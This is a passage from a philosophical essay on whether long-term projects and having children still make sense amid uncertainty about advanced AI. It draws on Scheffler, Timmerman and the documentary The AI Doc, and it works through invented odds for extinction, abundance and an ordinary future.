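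Many readers tried to cheer her up. Some pointed out that people still enjoy chess although computers play it far better. Others thought she would have said the same about the industrial revolution, or that a well-aligned AI could give her whatever life she wanted, including one that took effort. One reader who shared her unease replied that this was almost the whole problem, because working something out feels different when you could just ask for the answer. Another thought that even if everyone agreed to live a normal life without AI's help, the agreement might not last, because anyone who secretly asked for 20 extra IQ points would gain an advantage.

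Scheffler's lectures suggest an answer to the point about chess. He thinks people enjoy games partly because they are a relief from things that really matter. A Monopoly player cares about her hotels for an evening and then goes back to worrying about her real house. He suspects, but isn't sure, that games might lose their appeal if nothing outside them mattered. Today's chess players have jobs and families that need them, so their enjoyment shows that people can be happy while machines beat them at one thing, but not that they would be happy if machines beat them at everything.

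Scheffler also thinks that living forever would undermine our values, because the shortage of time forces us to decide what is worth doing. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, replied that even immortals have deadlines, since they could miss a unique opportunity and regret it forever. This seems right, since a daughter is three for only one year, however long her father lives. A solved world would remove most kinds of scarcity, but particular moments with particular people would still be scarce.

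Timmerman's paper gives a reason to take Grace's distress seriously even if the replacements turn out to be better. He describes a family who spend years studying art history for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their first visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum. Timmerman thinks they should be glad about the holiday and may still lament the Louvre. The more central a lost hope was to someone's identity, the more reason they have to mourn it. A translator who has spent thirty years perfecting her craft could, without inconsistency, both welcome a world that no longer needs translators and grieve.

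### What different projects need

Some projects need a long future, some need scarcity, many need both, and a few need neither. Suppose someone expects one of three things within thirty years: a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance that machines do everything better than people and make everyone rich, and a 50% chance of a fairly ordinary world. (These odds are invented.) Here is how four projects fare:

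| Project | What would make it pointless | Chance that it keeps its point |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small language alive for later generations | Extinction | 80% |
| Being the neighbour who can fix anything | Machines that do it better | 70% |
| Thirty years of research towards a cure | Either | 50% |
| Darts with friends on Thursdays | Neither | 100% |

Extinction would end boiler repairs and evenings of darts, but it wouldn't make the earlier ones a waste, because the repairs kept people warm and the evenings were fun.

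The percentages show how much to discount each project, but not how much it was worth before the discount. A 50% chance of helping to cure a disease may well be worth more than any amount of darts. One of Grace's readers wrote that he had basically abandoned all plans longer than five years. At these odds that would be a mistake, because he would be giving up every long project over futures that are no more likely than an ordinary one.

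People can also rescue a project by changing what they want from it. If an AI proves a famous conjecture, a mathematician who hoped to prove it first loses her chance, but she may find studying the proof very rewarding if what she now wants is to understand why the conjecture is true.

### Having a child

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is about a man expecting a child. *The AI Doc*, a synopsis from the film festival FLIFF, says Roher is trying to understand the world his child will inherit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, thinks the film works because Roher really did marry, have a child, become afraid of what AI would mean for his son, and go looking for reasons to be optimistic. In Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026), Roher says an "apocaloptimist" refuses to accept that AI will either end the world or save it.

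Roher's wife is already pregnant in the film, and he asks about AI because he is going to be a father. Someone still deciding whether to have a child has to ask why they want one, and whether those reasons depend on a long future or a world of scarcity.

Scheffler thought people would be less keen to have children who were going to die within thirty days of their parents. But if someone has a baby at 30 and dies at 85, the child still lives to 55, which is longer than most people in history have lived. Concern for the child therefore can't be the only reason for hesitating. Parents may also want grandchildren, or want their family and its traditions to continue, and these hopes need a long future. AI could be much worse for children than Scheffler's asteroid, since a child might die at six.

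Griffin Gooch's *Having Kids When There's Never a Good Time to Have Kids* starts from Roher's film and argues that there has never been an ideal time to have children, and that people have had them anyway. The argument has some historical support, since perhaps half of all children used to die before growing up, so even a 50% chance of losing a child would not be new. But many of those parents had little choice, and the risks to their children were partly independent. If each of four children has an independent 50% chance of growing up, the chance that at least one will is about 94% (1 − 0.5^4). If there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone and it otherwise kills no one, the chance that at least one child grows up stays at 50% however many children a couple has.

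Paradise would remove other reasons for having children, such as wanting someone to take over the farm or provide support in old age. It would also make much of parents' worry about schools and careers unnecessary. A machine might even be a more patient parent, but a small child usually wants its own mother or father, and parents don't have to be the best readers available to have a reason to read bedtime stories. The love and company that many people want from having children don't depend on a long future or on scarcity.

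Timmerman points out that people build much of their lives around the hope of having children, choosing jobs, homes and partners with that in mind. Giving up that hope would therefore be a large and certain loss, which people should weigh against a danger that may never come.

A 35-year-old who wants a child might prefer to wait until the future of AI is clearer. If AI turns out very well, waiting may do little harm, since medicine might let people have children at any age. If the future is ordinary, waiting could mean never having a child. If everyone dies, waiting means the child never lives. So for someone worried about the child's future, waiting makes sense mainly if they think that a short, happy childhood is worse than never living, and that doom is likely enough to justify the risk of ending up childless in an ordinary world.
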